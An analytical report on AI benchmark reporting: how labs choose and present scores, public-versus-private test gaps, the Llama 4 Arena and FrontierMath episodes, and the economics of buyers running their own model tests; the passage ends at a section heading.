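| Choice | Model and benchmark | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 68.7% within four attempts | 55.9% in one |
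| Partial credit | Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0 | 77.9% of the available credit | 41.7% of tasks complete |
| Partial credit | Fable 5.1, Legal Agent Benchmark | 90.8% of criteria met | 19.1% of tasks with every criterion met |
| Subset | Fable 5.1, OfficeQA | 80.2% on the full set | 69.0% on the harder "Pro" subset |

SRE-Bench asks models to work out how a program operates without its source code. If a model had the same chance p of solving every task, and its attempts were independent, it would solve a task at least once in k attempts with probability

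1 − (1 − p)^k

For Sol, this gives 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%. The real figure was much lower because Sol tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Extra attempts help a buyer only if something, such as a good set of tests, can pick out the correct one. OpenAI put the single-attempt score in its table and mentioned the four-attempt score in the text, which seems fair.

For someone who needs a model to work every time, the useful figure is how often it succeeds on every one of several runs. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% on all of eight runs.

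Partial credit makes an even bigger difference. A draft that meets 90.8% of the criteria may still be useful to a lawyer who has to fix any missing points, but a company that wants to send documents out unchecked should go by the 19.1% score, which gives no partial credit. For OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic and Meta publish scores with and without partial credit, while OpenAI's table has only the score with it.

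Companies sometimes leave out tasks for good reasons. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark for rebuilding software, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. Fable 5.1's score of 87.6% on the remaining 166 tasks may therefore be a better measure, but a buyer can't compare it with a score on all 200.

The range of a chart's axis affects only how large a difference looks. Below a chart comparing measures of its models' apparent wellbeing, Anthropic warns that the shortened axes magnify the differences between bars. On a scale from 1 to 10, Opus 5 scored 7.15 and Mythos 5.1 scored 6.83. The bar for Opus is 5% taller than the bar for Mythos if the axis starts at 1, and 39% taller if it starts at 6.

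### Four coding scores in one week

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, in the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced new models. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). All four companies had a score on DeepSWE:

| Model | Launch score | What is known about the test |
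|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own run at max effort, with a harness called mini-swe-agent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's best score at any effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Close to the 74% on Datacurve's leaderboard, at high effort |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's own average over five runs |

Marie points out that someone who relied on these scores would conclude that Muse Spark was the best model for coding and that Fable was far behind. Meta took its rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, according to Tenten, but its own score came from a test it ran itself. The companies tested their models separately and disclosed only part of their methods.

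The order of the top three means very little. Only 1.7 points separate them, and *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* lists a margin of error of about 4 points either way for a strong model on Datacurve's leaderboard. As Epoch AI explains, that margin covers only variation between runs, not variation from the choice of tasks.

Fable's deficit is too large to dismiss as variation between runs. Anthropic reviewed Fable's failed attempts and attributes some to the grader. It says that on ambiguous tasks Fable sometimes did more than necessary, such as checking inputs for errors, and the hidden tests rejected the result. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the grader, though, and Epoch AI says the tests check a program's behaviour rather than one particular solution. Yao and colleagues' audit also found that DeepSWE's tests accepted many incomplete solutions. The tests may be too strict on some tasks and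 too lenient on others, and in either case a model's rank depends partly on how well its usual approach suits the tests.

Other results put Fable ahead of Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines results from many software engineering benchmarks and scores Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code from real companies, and Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by Astra. That test has only ten tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, a buyer choosing between the two for coding would have had little reason to rule out Fable based on DeepSWE.

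### How two equal models can both win

Suppose two companies test equally good models on the same 20 benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. Chance alone determines which model leads on each benchmark, so each model will lead on about ten.

If each company wants a chart with six rows, there is a 96% chance that both models lead on at least six of the 20 benchmarks. The difference between two scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and a company's six largest leads will average about 4.7 points. Every number in the two charts would be accurate, but the charts would show opposite winners by a clear margin.

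A slightly worse model can also come out ahead in a release chart. If its true ability is 2 points lower on every benchmark, it will still lead on about 32% of them, or about six of the 20.

These examples assume that luck is independent across benchmarks and that the models are equally suited to each one. Real models have different strengths, which gives companies even more favorable results to choose from. An average over all 20 benchmarks would be much harder to manipulate, because the standard error of the average difference is only 4.2/√20, or about 0.9 points.

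### Comparing models across many benchmarks

Averaging published scores works poorly because companies report different benchmarks, some much harder than others. Several benchmarks may also be near-copies of one another, so an average gives too much weight to the skill they test. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes keeping all usable scores and adjusting for these problems.

Their method first estimates how a benchmark's scores depend on a model's general ability:

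expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 should score 98% on an easy benchmark (b = −1) and 50% on a hard one (b = 1). A model with an ability of 0 should score 84% on the easy benchmark and 16% on the hard one. A 14-point lead on the easy benchmark and a 34-point lead on the hard one therefore reflect the same difference in ability.

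The method then gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Each benchmark's weight is one divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the pool, including itself. Three identical benchmarks that resemble no others each get a weight of one third, so together they count as one benchmark. But if a model has a reported score on only one of the three, that skill gets a weight of only one third for that model. To avoid this, Lin and Lin also tried calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for it.

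They tested the method on 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The full pool predicted rankings on withheld benchmarks better than a selected set of ten did, with an average rank correlation of 0.839 instead of 0.804. The similarity weights predicted no better than equal weights did (0.840), but they made the ranking harder to distort. When the researchers added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places under the similarity weights, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

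Only about 10% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, and the analysis takes the reported scores as given. If a company reports only the benchmarks on which its model did unusually well, the estimate of the model's ability will be too high, and no weighting of the published scores can recover the missing ones.

A single ability score can also hide differences between skills that matter to a buyer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses similar curves, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164. Lee shows that Astra's lead comes from mathematics and that Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering.

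### The companies' case

Companies have good reasons for many of these choices. A chart has limited room, and a row is of little use once every model scores well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. New abilities also need new tests. All 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as tests of strategic planning by AI agents dated from 2025.

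A company's own benchmark can make its model look worse. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so it built the newer set of Chrome flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer set may simply be harder, but OpenAI published the lower score when it could have reported only the 100%.

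Companies also disclose unfavourable results. OpenAI's table shows that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, below Fable 5.1's 65.0%. Anthropic's system card of about 200 pages reports the weak DeepSWE result and says that Fable's training data may have included some of the papers behind a mathematics benchmark. A buyer who reads only the chart will miss much of this.

Limited space explains why a release chart is short, but not why the company chose those benchmarks. A web page has room for a longer table below the chart, where the company could keep every benchmark from its previous release for at least one more release, run with the same harness and settings. Readers would then see which scores had fallen, as well as the new benchmarks the company wanted to show.

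## Whether labs tune for benchmarks deliberately, and how much it matters

A company chooses the rows of its release chart on purpose, and it can defend most of those choices. The more serious accusation is that labs shape the models themselves to do well on tests rather than to be useful. That accusation rests on four premises:

1. Labs gain from higher scores.
2. They have the means to raise scores without making a model more useful.
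3. Their models do better on public tests than on comparable tests they haven't seen.
4. This gap comes from choices aimed at the score, not from accident.

The first two are easy to support but prove little, since most companies have some motive and opportunity to exaggerate. The third is hard for outsiders to measure, but possible. The fourth concerns intent, and the best evidence for it comes from one episode, Meta's release of Llama 4.

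### Motive and means

A lab that beats the best score on a well-known benchmark wins citations, downloads and public trust, according to *The Benchmark Trap*. The Decoder adds that benchmark results help attract investment. There are smaller incentives too. Heiner mentions that people have bet millions of dollars on Arena's rankings, and that a lab's internal politics can push a team to keep chasing a benchmark score.

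AI companies have a limited incentive to tune for benchmarks because they depend on repeat use. Customers who find that a model performs worse than they expected from its benchmark scores can often switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code.

A lab can tune for a benchmark by training on similar tasks, testing many versions of its model, or picking favourable settings. Heiner also reports hearsay, without naming a company, about a cruder method in which a company hires people to vote on Arena and has its model mark its answers so that the voters know which to choose. Keeping a test private blocks only some of these methods. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that a lab can still try many versions in private and disclose only the good results.

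### Public tests and unseen tests

A private test is often harder than the public one, in which case every model's score drops. Only unequal drops can be evidence of gaming, and even those may just reflect the added difficulty, because weaker models usually lose more points on a harder test.

Suppose a private test divides every model's odds of success by four. A model that solves 90% of the public tasks has odds of 9 to 1. On the private test, its odds fall to 2.25 to 1, so it solves 69%. For a model that solves 75% of the public tasks, the odds fall from 3:1 to 0.75:1, so it solves 43%. The first model loses 21 percentage points and the second loses 32, although neither had a special advantage on the public test. It is therefore better to compare changes in odds than changes in points.

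The most useful recent figures are in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It includes scores on SWE-bench Verified, the public set of Python bug fixes, and on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. The table adds two models from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026). Ranks are in brackets.

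| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6% (1) | 80.1% (1) | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1% (2) | 60.7% (3) | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0% (3) | 78.0% (2) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% (4) | 60% (4) | 19 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3% (5) | 41.7% (6) | 33.6 | 4.3 |
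| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6% (6) | 43.8% (5) | 29.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% (7) | 41% (7) | 32 | 3.9 |

The two Chinese open-weight models lost about as many points as GPT-5.4 mini and more than the other closed models. When the drop is measured in odds, GLM-5.2 lost no more than Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek lost slightly less. So these two tests don't show that open-weight developers tune harder for public benchmarks than developers of closed models do.

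The clearest reversal is between two closed American models. Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17 points behind on the private one, a gap of more than three standard errors. Opus 4.8 also beats its predecessor Opus 4.6 by 8 points on the public test but by less than one point on the private test, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true private gain could be larger.

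Leaked test material may have helped Opus. Heiner's company, Surge AI, tested an Opus model's recall of SWE-bench Verified against its recall of the rest of the same software projects, and found clear signs that it had memorised a lot of the benchmark. But OpenAI's models had also memorised parts of it. Alternatively, GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at translating programs, which is a different skill from fixing bugs. PortBench also gives partial credit, so the odds in the table are approximate.

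A comparison of public and private scores is easier to interpret when the tasks come from the same pool. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) released a random half of the 1,000 tasks in *MCP-Atlas* and kept the other half private. Each task requires a model to answer a question using tools such as search engines, databases and code repositories. Of the 20 models tested, only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half.

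| Developer | Models | Average lead on the public half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 8.4 points |
| Google | 4 | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.8 points |
| Open-weight developers | 3 | 3.8 points |

Some of this lead could be chance. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, the difference between two random halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of 2.9 points. Every model was tested on the same two halves, so an easier public half would have raised all of their public scores. That could explain a shared lead of about five points, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's lead was larger than everyone else's.

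Leaked tasks don't explain it well either. All six OpenAI models had leads of at least 7 points, including o3 Pro, which came out in June 2025, eight months before the paper, and so is unlikely to have trained on the tasks. The public half may happen to suit OpenAI's models, or their connection to the harness may have mattered. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

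Another approach is to compare the tests a developer chose with tests that someone else chose in advance. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the set that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, nearly matching Opus 4.6's 91%. It scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private reasoning puzzles, which only a few outsiders have seen, while Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

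This is good evidence that DeepSeek's chart flattered its model, but not that DeepSeek trained for the chart. A company that merely left out its weak results would produce the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also looks strong on its developer's chart. It beats Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

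Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index, while CAISI puts DeepSeek's lag at eight months. The two estimates cover different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of private tests. Lambert (2026) objects to describing the gap with a single number, because it hides which abilities the open models have and lack.

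Newly built tasks are one way to check the latest models. On 1 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%. Astra's score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so its lead over Fable could be luck, but its lead over the Google models is probably real.

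*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported its first results at launch, when OpenAI and Anthropic had had almost no time to train on the tasks. Their models still scored highest, and open-weight models were "meaningfully behind". SemiAnalysis had 14 specialised data companies make the tasks. Such companies often supply training tasks to labs too, so the style of the tasks may have been familiar even if the tasks were new.

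The third premise therefore has only moderate support. Models score higher on public tests than on unseen ones, by a few points in the cleanest comparison. The larger gaps come from comparisons where the tests also differ in difficulty or in the skills they require.

### Llama 4 on Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model, which put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who downloaded Maverick found it less impressive, particularly at coding.

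The model on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one Meta released, and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had been impressed by its second place. "I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print," he told The Verge, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Arena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In these, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji, according to The Decoder. In a statement posted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, below much older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according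 to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. It had labelled this one experimental, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But heise online also notes that readers couldn't tell from the leaderboard that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model. A developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a model that ranked 30 places lower.

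A more serious allegation circulated at the same time. In an anonymous post on 1Point3Acres, a Chinese-language forum, someone claiming to be a former Meta employee wrote that managers had told staff to mix benchmark test sets into the later stages of training to meet internal targets. The post, described in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, included no proof. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, said that claims of training on test sets were "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports.

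In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode with the Financial Times. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Results were fudged a little bit." He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

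LeCun was about to start his own company and was critical of Meta's direction, so he wasn't a neutral witness. Still, his account fits what Arena found and suggests that the switching went beyond Arena. It doesn't support the separate claim about test sets.

Meta probably used the released Maverick, or a very similar model, for its published GPQA Diamond score. Epoch AI ran the released model on that benchmark and got 67%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with Meta's 69.8%. This result can't settle whether Maverick had trained on the questions, because a model that had memorised them would have done equally well in Epoch AI's run.

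The fourth premise therefore holds for Arena. Meta customised a model for the voters, had 27 private variants to choose from, and advertised the winner's score when it announced a different model, none of which was plausibly accidental.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians with OpenAI's funding. The evidence of gaming is much weaker here than for Llama 4, though critics have often cited the two together as examples.

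Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes OpenAI's role. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it could see all of the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this role and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI did not explain who could see the problems until the following month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known an AI company was paying for them, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them.

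OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, according to an Epoch AI reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A lab could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose which version of a model to release, which would produce a selection effect.

Suspicion grew when OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while most rivals solved about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that both the model and the test had changed between the two results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and notes that OpenAI's score was for an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's was for 290.

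o3's low score in Epoch AI's test is evidence against training on the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290, so a model that had memorised them should have done well in that test too. The 15-point gap seems more likely to come from differences in harness and computing power, which affect many release charts. The higher score still misled anyone who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of the problems.

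Later models allow a more direct check because Epoch AI holds out some solutions. The table combines results on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
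| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but only 53 solutions were held out, so the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The results show no sign of a large advantage, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest one.

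By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revised tier has 41 private problems, so Astra missed about one. At least 11 of the 41 should come from the 20 that Epoch AI had held out, even if it removed or published as many of those 20 as possible. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to those held-out problems, Astra solved nearly all of the ones it couldn't have trained on.

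*The Benchmark Trap* argues that OpenAI's FrontierMath deal undermined trustworthy benchmarking whether or not OpenAI used the problems. That is a fair criticism of the secrecy and of giving one company access its rivals lacked. But access only gave OpenAI the opportunity to cheat and does not show that it did. With Llama 4, outsiders could compare the leaderboard model with the one Meta released, but nobody has produced similar evidence for FrontierMath.

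### The case for the labs

Independent tests usually reproduce the scores that labs publish. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight leading developers' models. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that companies don't invent their scores, and that switching models, as Meta did on Arena, is uncommon on this benchmark. It doesn't address contamination or benchmark-directed training.

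Labs also sometimes act against their own interests. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an audit that counted against its own models as well as its rivals', though it lost little because scores there had nearly stopped rising. Several labs publish the filters they use to keep test questions out of training data, though these miss some, and Heiner, who is otherwise critical of the labs, says they work hard to keep test data out. A lab determined to cheat would have little reason to audit its benchmarks or publish what it found.

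Another argument is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. CAISI fits curves much like Lin and Lin's, with a single level of ability for each model, and reports that they predict results well. In Lin and Lin's study, predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.84. If labs were raising a few chosen scores far above their models' real ability, those scores should stand out from the rest.

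Correlation is less reassuring for a choice between leading models. Let A be the standard deviation of ability among the models, and B the standard deviation of everything specific to one benchmark, including luck. If the specific parts are independent, two benchmarks have a correlation of

A² / (A² + B²)

If A is 12 points and B is 5, the correlation is 144/169, or 0.85. Among a handful of leading models, A might be only 3 points, which lowers the correlation to 9/34, or 0.26, even though the benchmarks are no worse. A high correlation across hundreds of models mostly reflects strong models beating weak ones.

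It also can't detect a lab that tunes for every public benchmark at once, because all of that lab's scores would rise together. Comparing a public test with a private one is more informative. For the seven models in the CAISI table, the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench is 0.93, and no model moves more than one place. One of the swaps, between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could lead a buyer to the wrong model.

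Benchmark scores can also differ from people's preferences. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report by the developers of an image generator, compares six image models and finds that the one people liked best, GPT-Image-2, ranked only in the middle on two automated benchmarks. On GenEval, one of those benchmarks, a configuration of the developers' own model scored 0.92, while the version they considered stronger scored 0.85. They deployed the lower-scoring version, which is a small piece of evidence for the labs' side, since a team that cared only about benchmark scores would have chosen the other one.

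The best argument for the labs is progress on tasks their models hadn't seen. GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems in two attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 in one attempt, and Astra now solves nearly all that remain. On GDPx, the top score rose from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks as new models came out. Contamination and lucky selection can't produce gains like these, and practice on similar tasks can produce them only by teaching skills that carry over.

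### Cheating, drift or a small distortion

The evidence could support three conclusions about the leading labs. They may cheat deliberately, by training on test questions or publishing scores for a model that is not available to anyone else. They may drift into gaming benchmarks under competitive pressure. Or the distortion may be small compared with real progress. The third conclusion could be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns the size of the effect rather than the intent.

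Llama 4 on Arena is the one well-documented case of deliberate deception, and LeCun's remarks suggest that Meta did something similar on other benchmarks. The direct evidence of deliberate training on test questions is an anonymous post that Meta denied. Models have certainly memorised test material, but that can happen by accident.

Drift explains more of the evidence. A team trying to beat a rival on a coding benchmark might add practice tasks of the same kind, try several versions of its model, keep the one with the best score and leave a weak result off the chart. Each step is ordinary engineering or marketing, and nobody on the team has to feel dishonest. *The Benchmark Trap* describes benchmarking as a set of normal practices that are individually defensible but cause harm together. The results fit this account. Newer models have had more practice with test formats, companies test many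 private variants, and DeepSeek's model looked better on the company's own chart than on CAISI's set.

Outsiders can rarely tell drift from cheating by scores alone, because a model that trained on leaked questions by accident may score the same as one whose developers added them on purpose. Outsiders would also need internal records or people willing to describe what happened, which is why LeCun's interview matters more than another table of results would.

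The size of the distortion is easier to judge. In the closest like-for-like comparisons, public scores are usually inflated by 0 to about 8 points, as with GSM1k's rewritten arithmetic problems in 2024 and MCP-Atlas's two halves in 2026. Maverick fell 30 places on Arena, a much larger effect, but Meta had entered a different model from the one it released.

Models have gone from solving about a quarter of held-out mathematics problems to nearly all of them in a year, so an error of up to 8 points hardly affects the conclusion that they have improved. But it matters a great deal when choosing between two models 3 points apart. Most buyers face that kind of choice, and drift can mislead them as much as cheating can.

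## Why buyers rely on published scores

A company may have good reasons to choose a model from a release chart even if it knows the scores could be off by several points. Testing models takes time and money, and the benefit of a better choice may not justify them.

### How companies choose models

There is little good evidence on how companies choose AI models. Most of it comes from small interview studies and from surveys of people who volunteered to answer, so it shows what some buyers do but not how common those practices are.

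For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seven mentioned using benchmarks or leaderboards to decide which models to try. None ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate their own product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying some prompts and judging the answers by feel. Most went on to collect feedback from users or experts. In this group, published scores mattered mainly for choosing which models to try.

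The researchers conducted the interviews in early 2025 and found participants through professional networks, social media and conferences. A larger study they cite, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from Microsoft, found that only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their AI features. Smaller companies are unlikely to be better equipped.

In a City of Amsterdam study, *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of the city's data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff struggled to connect a leaderboard score with what a model would do for their project. Yet they said that seeing raw scores would make them more likely to pick the top-scoring model, even if another model worked just as well in practice and suited the city's other priorities better.

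The city now publishes an overview of more than 30 models that replaces raw quality scores with ratings from 1 to 5, so that small differences no longer look decisive. The ratings appear next to cost, energy use and social bias, and no model is best on everything. Buyers within one organisation may also disagree about what matters. The city's expert advisers cared most about energy use and bias, while the 429 chatbot users who answered a survey ranked quality and factual accuracy well above both.

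### What makes a shared score attractive

Published scores are free to read, whereas a private test costs about the same however much the company will use the model. To detect a three-point difference between two models, a company that spends $5,000 a year on them needs as many test cases as one that spends $5 million. Large companies can afford private tests more easily. Salesforce, for example, built an internal benchmark for sales tasks such as finding and nurturing leads, according to Fortune (2025).

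New models also arrive faster than many teams can test them. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. A team that needs two months to build a test could finish just as the model becomes outdated. This reason is weaker once the team has built the test, because it can run the same test on the next model for much less.

Many teams also lack labelled examples, which are past inputs paired with correct or acceptable results. An insurer may have a million old claims but no record of which decisions were right, and the people who could judge them are busy with new claims. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams found labelling prohibitively expensive. It is especially expensive where mistakes are hard to spot. One of their participants worked on software that writes up medical consultations, where a single wrong word can change the meaning of a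 report.

A single number is also easy to explain. One participant reported only an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, because colleagues could follow one number without knowing exactly what it measured. A rank on a well-known leaderboard is even easier to explain, since a manager can look it up. It probably also protects the person who chose the model. If the model disappoints, it is easier to defend having picked the top-ranked model than having picked the fourth because it did best on 80 of your own examples.

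And testing doesn't guarantee a good result. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of 140 readers and panel members. Among respondents whose companies test AI features before release, 61% said that at least one feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. The survey doesn't compare these companies with ones that don't test, so it isn't evidence that testing is useless. But a manager who has seen such a failure may be reluctant to pay for more tests.

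### Why there are too few independent tests

If testing is too expensive for one company, many could share the cost, but test results are what economists call a public good. Any number of buyers can use the same result, and it is hard to keep it from those who haven't paid.

Suppose a careful comparison of models on insurance claims costs $60,000, and each of 40 insurers would gain $5,000 from knowing the result. The comparison is worth $200,000 in total, more than three times its cost, but no insurer would pay for it alone. Twelve could split the bill and break even, while the other 28 got the result free. Each insurer would rather get it free, so the comparison may never happen.

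Test results are hard to sell because the most valuable part is often the name of the best model, which a customer can pass on in one sentence. The results also lose value within months as new models come out. If the tester publishes the questions so that others can check its work, labs can train on them, but if it keeps them private, buyers have to take more on trust.

An insurer that tests models itself has little reason to publish the results. They might help its competitors, and the test cases may contain customers' data.

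AI companies have much more to gain from a test than any single buyer does, because a better rank can bring in many customers. So they pay for much of the testing, by building benchmarks or hiring testers. According to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, companies selling web search tools built their own benchmarks because the existing ones were unrealistic or their answers had leaked. This left customers with several vendors' tests but no common one.

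Governments fund some testing through CAISI and Amsterdam's model overview, and companies such as Cognition and Surge AI publish benchmarks that also advertise their main business. These tests cover popular uses such as coding much better than, say, Dutch municipal letters or marine insurance, where each test would benefit fewer buyers.

### When a private test pays for itself

A private test is worth money only if it changes the decision. Let S be a company's yearly spending on a model and p the chance that a test leads it to choose a different one. Let g be the average yearly gain from that change, as a share of S, and C the yearly cost of testing. Then

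expected net gain = p × g × S − C

and the test pays for itself once spending is above

S = C / (p × g)

Suppose a company's own test costs $15,000 in its first year, mostly in staff time, and has a 20% chance of changing which model the company chooses. If a change saves 15% of spending on average, the test breaks even at annual spending of $500,000, or 15,000 / (0.20 × 0.15). A company that spends $100,000 a year can expect to save only $3,000 by testing, so it should use the published scores, while one that spends $2 million can expect to save $60,000 and should test.

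These inputs are guesses, and the break-even spending depends heavily on them. The table shows how it changes with other inputs if the test still costs $15,000.

| Chance that the test changes the choice | Gain of 5% | Gain of 15% | Gain of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| 40% | $750,000 | $250,000 | $75,000 |

A buyer can save about 50% when two models perform about equally well at very different prices. On Vals AI's main index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9% at a cost of $15.68 per test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% at $32.14. A company that could switch from Opus to Argon with no loss of quality, and with similar costs on its own tasks, would cut its bill by 51%. The published figures suggest that the switch is worth considering, and the company can then run a private test to check whether quality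 holds up on its own work.

The gain, g, should also be an average over good and bad changes. A small test will sometimes favour the worse of two similar models by luck, and each mistake reduces g. If the test is wrong almost as often as it is right, g is close to zero and the test isn't worth running at any level of spending.

After the first year, the company already has its test cases. If updating and rerunning them costs $5,000 a year, the break-even point in the main example falls from $500,000 to about $167,000.

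For many companies, the model's mistakes cost more than the model does. Suppose an insurer pays 25 cents per claim to process 200,000 claims a year, or $50,000 in total, and a more accurate model would make two fewer mistakes per 100 claims, or 4,000 fewer a year. If each mistake takes $10 of staff time to fix, the better model saves $40,000 a year. If a test has a 20% chance of finding that model, its expected value is $8,000, which is still less than the test costs. If each mistake costs $50, the expected value is $40,000, and the insurer should test even though its model bill is only a tenth of the $500,000 threshold. One of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake".

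### Testing before a switch

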